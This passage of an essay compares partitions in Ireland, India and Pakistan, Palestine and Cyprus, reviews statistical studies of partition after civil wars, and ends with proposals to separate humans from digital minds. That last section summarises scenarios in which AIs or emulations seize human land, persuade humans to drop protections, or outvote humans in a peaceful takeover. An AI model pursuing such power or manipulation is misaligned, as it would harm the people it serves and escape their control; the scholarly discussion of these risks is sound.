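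The Irish Times' *How would a Border poll on Irish unity get called* (2026) sets out the Agreement's rules for a vote on unity. The Northern Ireland secretary, a British minister, may call a vote at any time, provided seven years have passed since the last one. The secretary must call one if it "appears likely" that most voters would choose a united Ireland. The Agreement does not define how to measure that likelihood. The Republic would also have to consent to unity.

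Opinion polls do not settle whether Northern Ireland would vote for a united Ireland. The Irish Times' *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (2026) averaged three years of polls and found 48 per cent for staying in the United Kingdom, 35 per cent for unity and 17 per cent unsure. Irish Republican News, which campaigns for unity, reports a closer result in *Irish unity momentum sets scene for referendum* (2026). Its figures, from a LucidTalk online poll in November 2026, are 46 per cent for the United Kingdom, 42 per cent for unity and 12 per cent undecided. Unity would need nearly nine in ten of the undecided to reach a majority on the three-year average, but only about two in three on the LucidTalk figures. IrishCentral's *Blowback for Burnham* reports a survey for European Movement Ireland in which 63 per cent of people in Northern Ireland favoured a united Ireland within the EU,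 though mentioning the EU may have attracted people who object more to Brexit than to the border.

In August 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in Belfast that a vote was "off the table". He argued that even talk of a referendum would divide people, as the votes on Brexit and Scottish independence had (Irish Times, *Andy Burnham in Belfast*, 2026). Sinn Féin replied that he had no right to set aside part of the Agreement. In November the Northern Ireland secretary, Chris Bryant, said he saw no sign that the conditions for a vote existed. He is right on the three-year average, but if later polls look like LucidTalk's, he or his successor will have to decide what "likely" means, under scrutiny from both communities.

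### Kashmir and the wars between India and Pakistan

Radcliffe's commissions had no authority over Jammu and Kashmir, because it was a princely state and its ruler could choose whether to join India or Pakistan. It had a Muslim majority, a Hindu maharaja and borders with both countries. The maharaja hesitated until October 1947, when armed tribesmen invaded from Pakistan, and then joined India in return for military help. The two countries fought until a ceasefire on 1 January 1949, which left India with about two-thirds of the state, including the Kashmir valley. The United Nations called for a plebiscite once troops had withdrawn, but India and Pakistan never agreed on the withdrawal and the vote never took place.

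India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir again in 1965 with little result. The war of 1971 began inside Pakistan, whose two wings lay about 1,600 kilometres apart on either side of India. The army, based in the west, tried to crush a movement for self-government in the east and by most estimates killed hundreds of thousands of people. India invaded that December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The region's deadliest conflict since 1947 was therefore mainly between people whom partition had put in the same country.

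An insurgency broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989 and has killed tens of thousands of people. India accuses Pakistan of arming and training the insurgents, while Pakistan says it gives them only moral and diplomatic support. Most of the Kashmir Valley's small Hindu minority fled in 1990.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the ceasefire line near Kargil. India drove them back in a war that killed around a thousand people, possibly more, but kept its forces on its own side of the line. If neither side dares to start a large war, a small attack becomes safer, because the attacker can expect a limited response. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Nuclear weapons may have prevented another war like that of 1971, but they have not stopped the fighting,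 and each crisis now carries a risk of nuclear escalation that did not exist in 1947.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May India launched air and missile strikes, called Operation Sindoor, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. India said it had struck only terrorist infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indus Waters Treaty to stay in abeyance till Pak ends terror*. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians.

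### How the Indus Waters Treaty divided the rivers

The day after the Pahalgam attack, India also suspended the treaty governing the rivers it shares with Pakistan. The water dispute dates from partition, which left the headworks of some Pakistani canals in India. In April 1948 the government of Indian Punjab shut off the supply to those canals for about a month.

The World Bank helped negotiate a treaty, which Nehru and Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, signed in September 1960. The treaty gave each country whole rivers. India got the three eastern ones, the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi, and Pakistan got the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* puts India's share of the water at about 20 per cent and Pakistan's at about 80 per cent. Pakistan had to build dams and long canals to carry western water to fields that the eastern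 rivers had irrigated, and India and foreign donors helped pay for them. Engineers separated much of the canal system that Chester thought no border could divide, but it took more than a decade and a great deal of money.

The division could not be complete, because the western rivers flow through Indian-held territory before they reach Pakistan. The treaty lets India use them for some irrigation and for hydroelectric dams, but limits how much water each dam can store. Storage matters because a large enough dam gives the upstream country power over the harvest downstream, even though it uses up no water. Suppose a river brings 100 units of water a day to the farms downstream. A dam that can store 50 units can delay only half a day's flow, but one that can store 3,000 can stop the river for a month in the sowing season and release the water after the crop has failed. *The river in between*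 (Khan, 2026) explains that the two governments' long dispute over India's Kishenganga and Ratle projects is about the storage limits.

The Indus Waters Treaty survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. India now says it will remain in "abeyance" until Pakistan irrevocably gives up its support for cross-border terrorism. Naho Mirumachi, who studies water politics at King's College London, says that the word does not appear in the treaty, which still legally stands (King's Global Affairs, 2026, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*). On 31 August 2026, a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled that India could not suspend the treaty alone. India rejected this ruling, and an earlier one in May on how much water its dams may store, because it considers the court illegal. The World Bank appointed both the court and a neutral expert in 2022, and India argues that the two cannot consider the same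 dispute at once.

So far Pakistan has lost more information than water. India no longer attends joint commission meetings or shares data on river flows. But Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reports that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs, and Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, judges that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away. If India builds the reservoirs, Pakistan will have a reason to attack them, or threaten to, before they are finished. Posen described the same pressure to attack early on a state that expects to lose its advantage.

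### Israel and Palestine after 1949

The armistice lines of 1949 separated Jews from Arabs more thoroughly than any earlier plan had proposed, but did not bring peace between the states on either side. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956. In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and captured the West Bank, Gaza, Sinai and the Golan Heights, bringing about a million Palestinians under its rule. Kaufmann argued that separated groups gain no safety by taking land full of hostile people, but many Israelis thought the extra territory made them safer, and others valued its holy places.

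Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 but failed to win back the land they had lost in 1967. Egypt then recovered Sinai through a peace treaty in 1979, and Jordan made peace in 1994. Both treaties have held. A defender of partition could fairly point out that recognised states with armies were able to make peace with Israel, while the Palestinians, who had no state, were not.

In the West Bank, Israel has been undoing the separation. About 500,000 Israelis now live in settlements there, and more than 200,000 live in East Jerusalem, among roughly three million Palestinians. Under the Oslo accords of the 1990s, the Palestinian Authority runs the towns, but Israel keeps full control of about 60 per cent of the West Bank. Negotiations on a final peace agreement failed in 2000, and about 3,000 Palestinians and 1,000 Israelis died in the uprising that followed. In 2024 the International Court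 of Justice advised that the occupation was unlawful and should end, but Israel rejected the opinion.

In Gaza, by contrast, Israel removed all its settlers and soldiers in 2005, leaving no Jewish residents inside the strip's guarded fence. The Islamist movement Hamas seized control from the Palestinian Authority in 2007. Israel and Egypt blockaded the territory, and Israel and Hamas fought several short wars. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the fence, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel's campaign had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not distinguish fighters from civilians. That is more than four times O'Leary's figure for deaths on both sides in the war of 1947–49.

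Gaza had no residual minority, so on Johnson's theory it should have been fairly safe from a new war. Chapman and Roeder's view that peace required two sovereign states explains what happened better, because Gaza did not control its airspace, its coast or most of its trade. Most of its people also come from families who lost homes inside Israel. Gaza is strong evidence that moving people apart is not enough for peace, but it doesn't show much about how two sovereign states would have behaved.

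### Statehood and the Yellow Line

Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a State of Palestine in September 2025, joining about 150 other countries. In November the United Nations Security Council endorsed President Trump's plan for Gaza in Resolution 2803. The resolution mentions only a possible pathway to statehood after Gaza has been rebuilt and the Palestinian Authority has reformed. Israel's government opposed a Palestinian state throughout.

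The ceasefire created a new line inside Gaza. Israeli troops withdrew to what the plan calls the Yellow Line, leaving Hamas in control of the other side, where nearly all of the roughly two million residents live. The National's *Gaza peace plan inches forward as Israel approves peacekeeping force* (2026) reported in July that Israel held more than half of the territory and had been steadily expanding the area behind the line.

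Under the plan, an international force would secure Gaza while Hamas disarmed and Israel withdrew, and a committee of Palestinian technocrats would run daily affairs. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* describes how the plan stalled. Hamas agreed in the summer of 2026 to surrender its weapons in stages as Israeli troops left, but Israel has not accepted that arrangement or let the committee into Gaza. Israel's election in October had no clear winner. On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved a first deployment of the force. Its commander said he was ready to receive up to 500 troops around Rafah within sixty days, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. Israel still rules out any reconstruction before Hamas disarms. Nickolay Mladenov, who heads the body overseeing the ceasefire, told the Security Council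 that both sides were to blame for the delays, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Officials Brief Trump And UN On Gaza Developments* (2026).

Soldiers from Morocco and Uganda would be stationed along Gaza's Yellow Line, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel approves initial deployment of Gaza stabilization force*. The Green Line in Cyprus also began as a temporary measure with foreign soldiers along it, and it has lasted more than sixty years.

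### Cyprus after 1974

The United Nations buffer zone runs about 180 kilometres across Cyprus. It is only a few metres wide in parts of the old city of Nicosia and several kilometres wide elsewhere. Lindley found that most incidents happened where it was narrow, because the soldiers on each side could see and taunt each other. In the mid-2000s the peacekeepers dealt with 60 to 80 incidents a month, many of them insults or searchlights shone across the line. Lindley counted fewer than 20 deaths in and along the zone between 1974 and 2007. O'Leary reports Kaufmann's count of 12 deaths up to 1998, or one every two years.

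Five of the deaths came in 1996. The Greek Cypriot government encouraged a mass motorcycle ride towards the north and helped the riders break into the buffer zone. A crowd on the Turkish side beat one demonstrator to death, and Turkish forces shot another after the funeral. The next year the government announced it would buy Russian air defence missiles. Turkey threatened to destroy them, and they never reached the island. Lindley thinks the government hoped a crisis would make other countries press for a settlement, and that it gave up such tactics when both attempts failed.

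In April 2003 the northern authorities opened crossings through the zone for the first time since the war. Many people crossed, with little trouble. A year later, each community voted on a plan by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, for a loose federation. The plan would have reduced the Turkish Cypriot area from 37 to 29 per cent of the island. About two-thirds of the displaced Greek Cypriots could then have gone home, but Turkish Cypriots would have had to leave about 60 villages. Most laws would have needed the support of at least a quarter of the senators from each community. About 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for the plan, but about 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against it.

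The Republic of Cyprus joined the European Union a week later anyway. The EU had already dropped its demand that a settlement come before membership, because keeping it would have let Turkey block the Republic from joining. Lindley points out that dropping the demand also gave up the EU's leverage over Greek Cypriots just when it was most needed.

The last full negotiations collapsed at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus pitches new proposal to ‘change dynamics’ of talks*. In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, by a large margin. On 9 November 2026 he and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, agreed to open two more crossings, which would bring the total to eleven, but set no date, according to the Greek news site iefimerida's *Κύπρος* (2026). They met again two weeks later, and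 the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Τα αφήνουν όλα στον Αντόνιο Γκουτέρες* called the results meagre. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has invited both men to New York on 10 December, three weeks before he leaves office, according to HuffPost's *Τριμερή συνάντηση για το Κυπριακό συγκαλεί ο Γ.Γ του ΟΗΕ* (2026). The two leaders still disagree about the method for formal talks.

### What keeps a conflict frozen

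Turkey keeps tens of thousands of soldiers in northern Cyprus, and Lindley estimated in 2007 that they could take the rest of the island in perhaps three days. He points out that the Greek Cypriots, who want to change the present arrangement, are much the weaker side. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan wanted change, and the ceasefire ended once it had used its oil money to become the stronger side. Kashmir has never frozen in the same way, because insurgents can attack Indian forces without defeating the Indian army, and nuclear weapons limit how India can respond. Outside troops may therefore preserve a ceasefire for decades, but only as long as the dissatisfied side expects to lose a war.

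Non-recognition makes it harder to turn a ceasefire into a settlement. The Republic of Cyprus claims the whole island, so it cannot treat the northern government as an equal without weakening its claim. Turkey does not recognise the Republic. Tothemaonline's *Κυπριακό* (2026) reports that at a climate summit Turkey hosted in Antalya in November 2026, President Erdoğan left the receiving line shortly before Christodoulides arrived. Even small practical matters, such as whose stamp goes on a form, can become arguments about status. The northern government also depends heavily on Turkish money because few others will deal with it directly, which gives Turkey more say over any agreement.

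Leaders on both sides can usually wait without losing much. Greek Cypriots already have a recognised state and EU membership, and Turkish Cypriots have an army to protect them. A leader who signed an agreement would have to tell some families that they would lose their homes, and others that they would never get theirs back. Lindley observes that the buffer zones in Cyprus, Korea and the Golan Heights all followed ceasefires, not peace agreements. Peacekeepers may make an agreement seem less urgent by making a ceasefire bearable. In Gaza, too, each side can say that the other has to move first.

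Waiting can be sensible in any one year but dangerous over decades. If a frozen conflict has a 2 per cent chance of returning to war each year, a leader who expects to be in office for five years faces a risk of about 10 per cent, which may seem better than the near certainty of an angry public. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With a yearly risk of only 0.2 per cent, it falls to about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the yearly risk in Cyprus, but after fifty quiet years it is probably low, though not necessarily close to zero.

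### Whether a frozen conflict counts as success

In *An Assessment of the Partition of Cyprus* (2007), Kaufmann proposed a stricter test than he had used in 1998. Under this test, a partition succeeds only if fewer people die than would be expected under any alternative, and if the peace lasts long enough for people to stop fearing new violence. He concluded that the Cypriot partition's net effect on deaths was uncertain, because Turkey invaded so soon after the coup that nobody can know what the new regime would have done. He guessed that without partition, violence would have kept recurring and would probably have killed more people in the end.

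His test is hard to meet if O'Leary is right that the events of 1974 left about 9,500 people dead or missing. If the chance of mass killing without the invasion was one in four, partition saved lives on average only if that killing would have left more than 38,000 people dead, nearly a third of all Turkish Cypriots at the time. If the chance was one in two, the threshold is 19,000. A lower death toll for 1974 would reduce both thresholds in proportion, and any later violence that partition prevented would also reduce them. But the coup regime fell within days, so fear of it cannot justify the deaths in the Turkish army's second offensive. Partition also does not account for all of the calm since 1974, because the communities had almost stopped fighting by 1968.

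Lindley views the division more favourably because he thinks it has greatly reduced conflict. In 2007 he saw no reason to replace a stable arrangement with a constitution much like the one that had failed in 1963. He proposed that the north give back more land than Annan had asked for in exchange for recognition, and that the north and Turkey both join the EU, where Cypriots could live and own property on either side of the line. Turkey's membership talks have been at a standstill since 2018, so his plan is not possible, at least for now.

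Kaufmann thought the long peace might have improved the chances of reunification. Lindley disagrees, citing a 2006 survey in which 63 per cent of Greek Cypriots aged 18 to 24 opposed living together with Turkish Cypriots, while 61 per cent of those aged 65 and over supported it. Many of the older people had lived near Turkish Cypriots before the war. The young had grown up without Turkish Cypriot neighbours, and under a settlement they would have to take risks for homes they had never seen.

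Cyprus still has the best record of the four if we count only the deaths that came after partition:

| | Deaths at the time of partition | Later deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 232 to 544 (Northern Ireland, 1920–22) | About 3,500 in the Troubles |
| India and Pakistan | 200,000 to 500,000, perhaps more | Hundreds of thousands in East Pakistan in 1971, and tens of thousands in Kashmir |
| Palestine | More than 16,000 | More than 67,000 in Gaza from 2023 to 2025, besides those in earlier wars |
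| Cyprus | About 7,500, and 2,000 missing | Fewer than 20 along the buffer zone by 2007 |

Partition did not cause all of the later deaths, and the populations differ enormously in size. Even so, a count that stops once the new border is stable would miss most of the killing in Ireland and Palestine. It would also miss the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which gave Ireland a peaceful way to change the border. Cyprus still has no such process after more than fifty years of quiet.

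## What comparisons across many civil wars show

The four partitions alone cannot show whether divided countries return to war more or less often than countries that stay whole. Since 2000, political scientists have tried to find out by comparing the civil wars fought since the Second World War. They record how each war ended and whether fighting resumed, then use statistics to allow for other differences, such as how rich the country was and how many people had died. The main studies use much of the same data but reach different conclusions.

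### Sambanis's 125 wars

Sambanis listed 125 civil wars since 1944, each with more than 1,000 deaths. He counted 21 partitions, including those that other states never recognised, and asked whether each war stayed over for at least two years. A simple tally of his list shows almost no difference:

| | Partitioned | Not partitioned |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 21 | 104 |
| No return to war within two years | 16 (76%) | 77 (74%) |
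| No lesser political violence either | 11 (52%) | 48 (46%) |

Eight of the 104 wars were still going on when he wrote. Without them, the share of unpartitioned countries that avoided a new war rises to 80 per cent.

After allowing for other differences, Sambanis concluded that partition did not help prevent another ethnic war. *Academe says “no” to partition* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that partition was associated with slightly more renewed war, though the difference could be due to chance. Negotiated settlements, strong government armies and long previous wars were all associated with a lower risk of renewed war.

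Some of his classifications are doubtful. He lists the Kashmir insurgency as a war that ended in 1994, though the killing continued for years. He also counts Vietnam's war of 1960–75 as a partition, though it ended with the country reunited. The partition of India passes the two-year test because the two years are counted from 1948, after the massacres of 1947.

Sambanis found some support for Kaufmann's claim that partition does not harm democracy. On a scale of up to 20, partitioned countries averaged 11.0 two years after the war, and the others averaged 8.4. Among ethnic wars, partition was associated with a gain of nearly six points after he controlled for income, the length of the war and earlier levels of democracy. But two years is a short time over which to judge a democracy. His table gives Pakistan and Bangladesh a score of 18 two years after their 1971 war, and by 1977 soldiers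 had overthrown both governments.

### Chapman and Roeder's seven partitions

In *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007), Chapman and Roeder objected that Sambanis had grouped recognised states with unrecognised ones such as northern Cyprus. They reduced his list to the 72 wars they considered disputes over nationhood. Only seven of these had produced recognised states: Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Croatia and Bosnia.

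Violence resumed within two years after 14 per cent of recognised partitions. The figure was 50 per cent for de facto partitions, 63 per cent for countries that kept a single government, and 67 per cent for those that gave the rebellious region autonomy. After Chapman and Roeder allowed for other differences, only recognised partition did significantly better than a single government.

They also looked at 144 states created between 1900 and 2002, including some that had separated peacefully. Among those created after 1954 that were at peace when they began, ethnic violence later broke out in 20 per cent of the states formed by partition and 22 per cent of the others. This is a fair reply to critics who expect new borders to produce unusually violent states. However, the comparison leaves out states already at war when they began, which made up about 15 per cent of the partitioned group and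 only 3 per cent of the rest.

They also did not find that two states formed from the same country were significantly more likely than other pairs of states to have armed disputes with each other. The estimate was closer to statistical significance when they looked only at the first 25 years after independence.

### How the result changed under reanalysis

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran Chapman and Roeder's main test on the same data and got the same numbers. They then changed one thing at a time. In the table below, a larger positive estimate means that recognised partition was associated with a better chance of peace. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

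| Test | Wars | Estimate for partition | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no renewed violence | 72 | 2.43 | Yes |
| No return to full-scale war | 72 | 1.35 | No |
| No renewed violence, nationalist wars only | 39 | 1.65 | No |
| No renewed violence, Croatia reclassified | 72 | 1.37 | Barely |

Chapman and Roeder counted any renewed violence as a failure, even if it was too small to be a war. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted only full-scale wars, the estimated effect of partition fell by almost half. This fits poorly with Chapman and Roeder's theory that separate governments keep disputes from escalating. If they were right, partition should prevent large wars at least as well as small clashes. But only 16 of the 72 wars had resumed at full scale, which makes any effect hard to detect.

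The choice of wars also affected the result. Chapman and Roeder meant their theory to apply where a group wanted a state of its own, but their list included the Algerian war that began in 1992 and a communist rebellion in Burma. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl judged that only 39 of the 72 wars fitted the theory. When they used only those wars, the estimate fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Dropping nearly half the cases was bound to make the estimate less certain, so this result does not show that partition has no effect.

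Even in the original test, the difference between recognised and de facto partition was not quite statistically significant, so the data only weakly support Chapman and Roeder's claim that sovereignty is the deciding factor.

### Whether Croatia had one war or two

The last line of the table depends on how Croatia is classified. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army, which local Serbs supported. The two sides signed a ceasefire in January 1992, as other countries were beginning to recognise Croatia. Serbs in the Krajina region, now a residual minority in the new state, then fought the Croatian government until the Croatian army overran them in August 1995.

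Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count two wars in Croatia. In their view, the war with Yugoslavia ended in a partition that failed, because violence soon returned, and the war over Krajina did not end in partition, because the Serbs there lost. Chapman and Roeder instead date the partition to 1995, so they credit it with the peace that followed. Changing the date to 1991 reduces their estimate of partition's effect by 44 per cent.

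Carter Johnson also declined to count a partition in 1992 because he thought the war had not ended, citing the siege of Dubrovnik and Croatian offensives in 1993. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl replied that most civilian deaths at Dubrovnik came in the autumn of 1991, and that the later offensives were against Krajina's own forces.

They are probably right about when Croatia separated from Yugoslavia, since its recognised border did not change in 1995. But they also write that the Krajina conflict reached the scale of a civil war only in 1995. By that dating, the 1991 partition succeeded if the test is two years without full-scale war, and failed only if the test also rules out lesser violence. A defender of Kaufmann could add that Croatia became peaceful after most of the Krajina Serbs, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 people, had fled.

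### Why seven cases cannot settle the matter

Among Chapman and Roeder's seven partitions, only Palestine returned to violence within two years. If recognised partitions really failed as often as single governments did, 63 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at most one failure in seven would be about 1 per cent, so Chapman and Roeder had reason to think the difference was real. If Croatia also counts as a failure, the chance of seeing at most two rises to about 7 per cent, which most researchers would not consider significant. This calculation is cruder than theirs, but it shows how much the result can depend on one country.

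By a standard calculation, one failure in seven is also consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. Even this range assumes that the seven cases are independent, which they are not. Croatia and Bosnia both came out of the collapse of Yugoslavia, and Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan, which an earlier partition had created.

### How partitioned countries differed beforehand

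Countries that divided after a war already differed from those that did not. In Chapman and Roeder's own figures, the seven partitioned countries had been much less democratic than the others before their wars. On their measure of war deaths, the typical war that ended in partition was about ten times as deadly as the typical war that left a single government. But the measure may also include displaced people, since its lowest value for any of the seven corresponds to about 137,000 deaths, far more than died in Palestine.

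If bloodier wars are more likely to resume, a simple comparison would make partition look less effective than it is, just as a drug may look useless if doctors give it only to their sickest patients. Other differences could make partition look more effective than it is. International peacekeepers were present after five of the seven partitions but only a third of the wars that left a single government. Where there were peacekeepers, peace lasted at nearly the same rate after recognised partitions (four of five) and de facto ones (five of seven).

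Chapman and Roeder allowed for these differences statistically, but they could not allow for things that researchers have no good measure of, such as whether a government has truly accepted the loss of territory. Other countries are much more willing to recognise a new state once the old government has accepted it, as Ethiopia's did with Eritrea in 1993. Recognition may therefore be partly a result of peace, which would make recognised partitions look more successful than de facto ones even if recognition itself did nothing to keep the peace.

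There are also few examples of the policy Kaufmann recommended. Carment and Rowlands, in *Vengeance and Intervention*, point out that outside powers have seldom supported separatists outright and have much more often backed the existing state. Most partitions in these lists happened because rebels or a neighbouring army won, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if other countries organised a separation to stop a war.

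Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl tried to reduce the problem by matching each partitioned country with similar countries that had stayed whole. In their own data on all civil wars, partition was associated with a 33-point lower chance of avoiding another war, a result just short of significance. When they applied the same method to Chapman and Roeder's data, partition was associated with a 29-point better outcome, also not significant. They could not find close matches for every partitioned country. With so few cases, the direction of the result depended on which dataset they used.

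### A longer list of wars

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl collected their own data on 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They drew up a strict list of 12 partitions and a longer list that added ten doubtful cases. They did not find that partition significantly reduced the risk of another war using either list, and whether the estimate was negative or positive depended on the list. They also found no benefit when they counted only partitions that had separated the groups very thoroughly, or when they followed each country until the end of 1999. Higher incomes and faster growth after the war predicted peace much better.

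They defined renewed war more broadly than Chapman and Roeder did. They included wars between the new states and wars involving new groups, because a partition can create grievances among people who took no part in the original fighting. For example, they suggest that the loss of Bangladesh in 1971 may have strengthened both the rebels' demands and the army's response in the insurgency that began in Pakistan's Baluchistan province in 1973. This is a reasonable way to judge partition's effect on a whole country, but it is a stricter test than asking only whether the original enemies fought again, which is the question Kaufmann's theory addresses.

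They also found that more ethnically diverse countries were more likely to return to war. That seems to favour partition only where it makes countries less diverse, which it does not always do. One index gives the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. Ethiopia scored 0.72 before it lost Eritrea, and afterwards Ethiopia scored about 0.80 and Eritrea 0.65.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl concluded that partition does not work in general and might work only under very limited conditions. They did not claim to have measured its true effect.

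### Johnson's index of separation

Kaufmann could dismiss many of these results because he never expected a border to bring peace while the groups remained mixed. Johnson (2008) tested Kaufmann's theory more directly in *Partitioning to Peace*, using his own index of how completely each partition had separated the groups.

Where the separation was complete, neither war nor low-level violence returned for at least five years. These partitions did better than those that left the groups mixed and than other endings to ethnic wars. Johnson puts the usual rate of renewed violence after ethnic civil wars at 60 per cent, counting any year with more than 25 deaths. If every country faced that risk, the chance of even four all staying peaceful would be less than 3 per cent, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the result.

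But complete separation is usually the work of an army, which may also be what keeps the peace. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point to Turkey's military strength in Cyprus and the Russian troops in Abkhazia. Bangladesh and Pakistan had little chance to fight again after 1971 because India lies between them. The index cannot distinguish the effect of moving people from the effect of these other obstacles to war.

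Five years may also be too short a test. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl describe the populations of Ethiopia and Eritrea as completely separated, yet the two countries went to war in 1998, seven years after their civil war ended, and tens of thousands of people died.

Johnson's finding that separation did not end the war in Abkhazia counts against a different part of Kaufmann's theory. If the ethnic security dilemma was driving the violence, the fighting should have died down as Georgians and Abkhaz moved apart. One war cannot refute the theory for all wars, but the finding weakens the case for moving people during a war.

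### Evidence from later years

Two quiet years are weak evidence of a lasting peace. Several partitions that passed the two-year test failed later. India and Pakistan went back to war in 1965, Georgia fought over South Ossetia again in 2008, and Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Countries that stayed whole have also returned to war after long intervals, so these failures do not show that partition did worse.

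The economists Michalopoulos and Papaioannou avoided part of the selection problem by studying Africa's colonial borders. European governments drew many of these borders with little knowledge of who lived there, so which ethnic groups they split was often close to accidental. Split groups were more likely than others to take part in ethnic civil wars and to suffer discrimination by the national government, and neighbouring countries were much more likely to send troops into their homelands.

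This supports the worry about minorities with a kin state next door, but it does not test Kaufmann's proposal to end ethnic wars by separating hostile groups. Colonial governments drew these borders for other reasons, and the borders divided single groups between states.

South Sudan became independent in July 2011, too late to be included in any of the earlier studies. Sudan had agreed to the referendum and was among the first countries to recognise the result. The two states fought over an oilfield the following spring but avoided a full-scale war. In December 2013, South Sudan's leaders and army split, starting a civil war that led to nearly 400,000 deaths by one estimate. Chapman and Roeder's measure would not count that war against the partition, because it was not between the original enemies. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's definition allows for such wars, but this one began more than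 two years after independence, so a two-year test starting from that date would also miss it.

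## Proposals to separate humans and digital minds, and their rivals

The civil-war studies cover peoples who already existed when someone proposed a border, but humans could still decide how to live with digital minds before creating any, or decide not to create them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, found no government or international organisation with a plan for them. The ideas so far come mostly from academics and essayists, some of whom describe separation without recommending it.

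### Human-only zones

The physicist Tegmark (2017) gives the most detailed map in *Life 3.0*. One of his twelve scenarios divides Earth into three kinds of zone. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. Humans, robots, uploads and hybrids share the mixed zones. The human-only zones ban machines with human-level general intelligence, along with technologically enhanced people. Life there is much like today's, but with less poverty and disease.

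The AIs in this scenario are so rich and capable that nobody could stop them from taking human land by force. The AIs have agreed to respect private property, which is the only law, and this agreement protects humans. Early on, groups of humans forbade anyone in their zones to sell property to non-humans, so the AIs could not buy them out. In the mixed zones, most landowners sold a little land to the AIs in return for a permanent income for themselves and their descendants.

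Tegmark doubts that this arrangement would last. One AI might overpower the others, and machines that need nothing from humans have little reason to respect human property. Even law-abiding machines could gradually acquire the land by persuading residents to campaign to end the sales ban. A parent might support that campaign to pay for a sick child's treatment. The zones also don't protect people from others on their own side. Because the law covers only property, someone could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy.

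### Emulations in a few crowded cities

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects humans and digital minds to live apart without any treaty. He assumes that cheap emulations of human brains, which he calls ems, arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so even short signal delays feel long, and two ems must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Most ems therefore crowd into a few cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space and the hardware may be as hot as boiling water. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said this would leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while", and added that he was describing this world, not advocating it.

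Humans in Hanson's scenario cannot earn wages, because ems do almost every job better, but their investments grow very quickly. Ems could take this wealth, but Hanson thinks they might instead treat humans as people now treat pensioners, whom they rarely kill or rob. He recommends "integrating and mixing em and human institutions", so the two populations would live in separate places under shared governments. This advice makes sense if the same property law protects ems' own savings, since they would then put themselves at risk by abolishing it for humans.

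According to a critique published by Econlib (2016), the speed of ems makes peace much harder to keep. Even a small risk of war in each em generation adds up, because many em generations pass during one human generation. At 1,000 times human speed, a generation of 25 years lasts about nine days. If each em generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of going to war with humans, the chance of at least one war in 25 calendar years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The yearly risk would probably also rise, according to the critique, because ems would soon develop their own identity.

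Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something else replaces it. The same calculation gives a risk of about 8 per cent over two years, but that is not very reassuring if nobody knows what will follow.

### Earth for humans and space for digital minds

Some writers hope that the two populations will want different places. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi expects humans and AIs to compete for land only for a time. AIs would then move into space, where energy is more plentiful, and might leave most of Earth to humans. Such a separation requires no agreement, but humans would have no protection if the AIs decided to use Earth as well.

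A more deliberate version would give each population its own government, with humans ruling Earth and digital minds ruling the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade on Earth but could not vote there. This is meant to prevent a peaceful takeover in which digital minds become citizens of human countries and multiply until they win every election. The plan relies on digital minds respecting the border, as powerful countries usually respect the borders of weak neighbours. They might stop if they came to believe humans were wasting resources that could support far more digital lives.

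The online essay *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes permanently reserving Earth or the Solar System for humans, but for a different reason. It assumes that humans will keep control of advanced AI and then have to choose what should fill the universe. People who fear being replaced may reject a future of digital minds even if it would be better, and the essay argues that they would think more clearly if their survival were guaranteed. This would require setting aside at most one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a one followed by 24 zeros).

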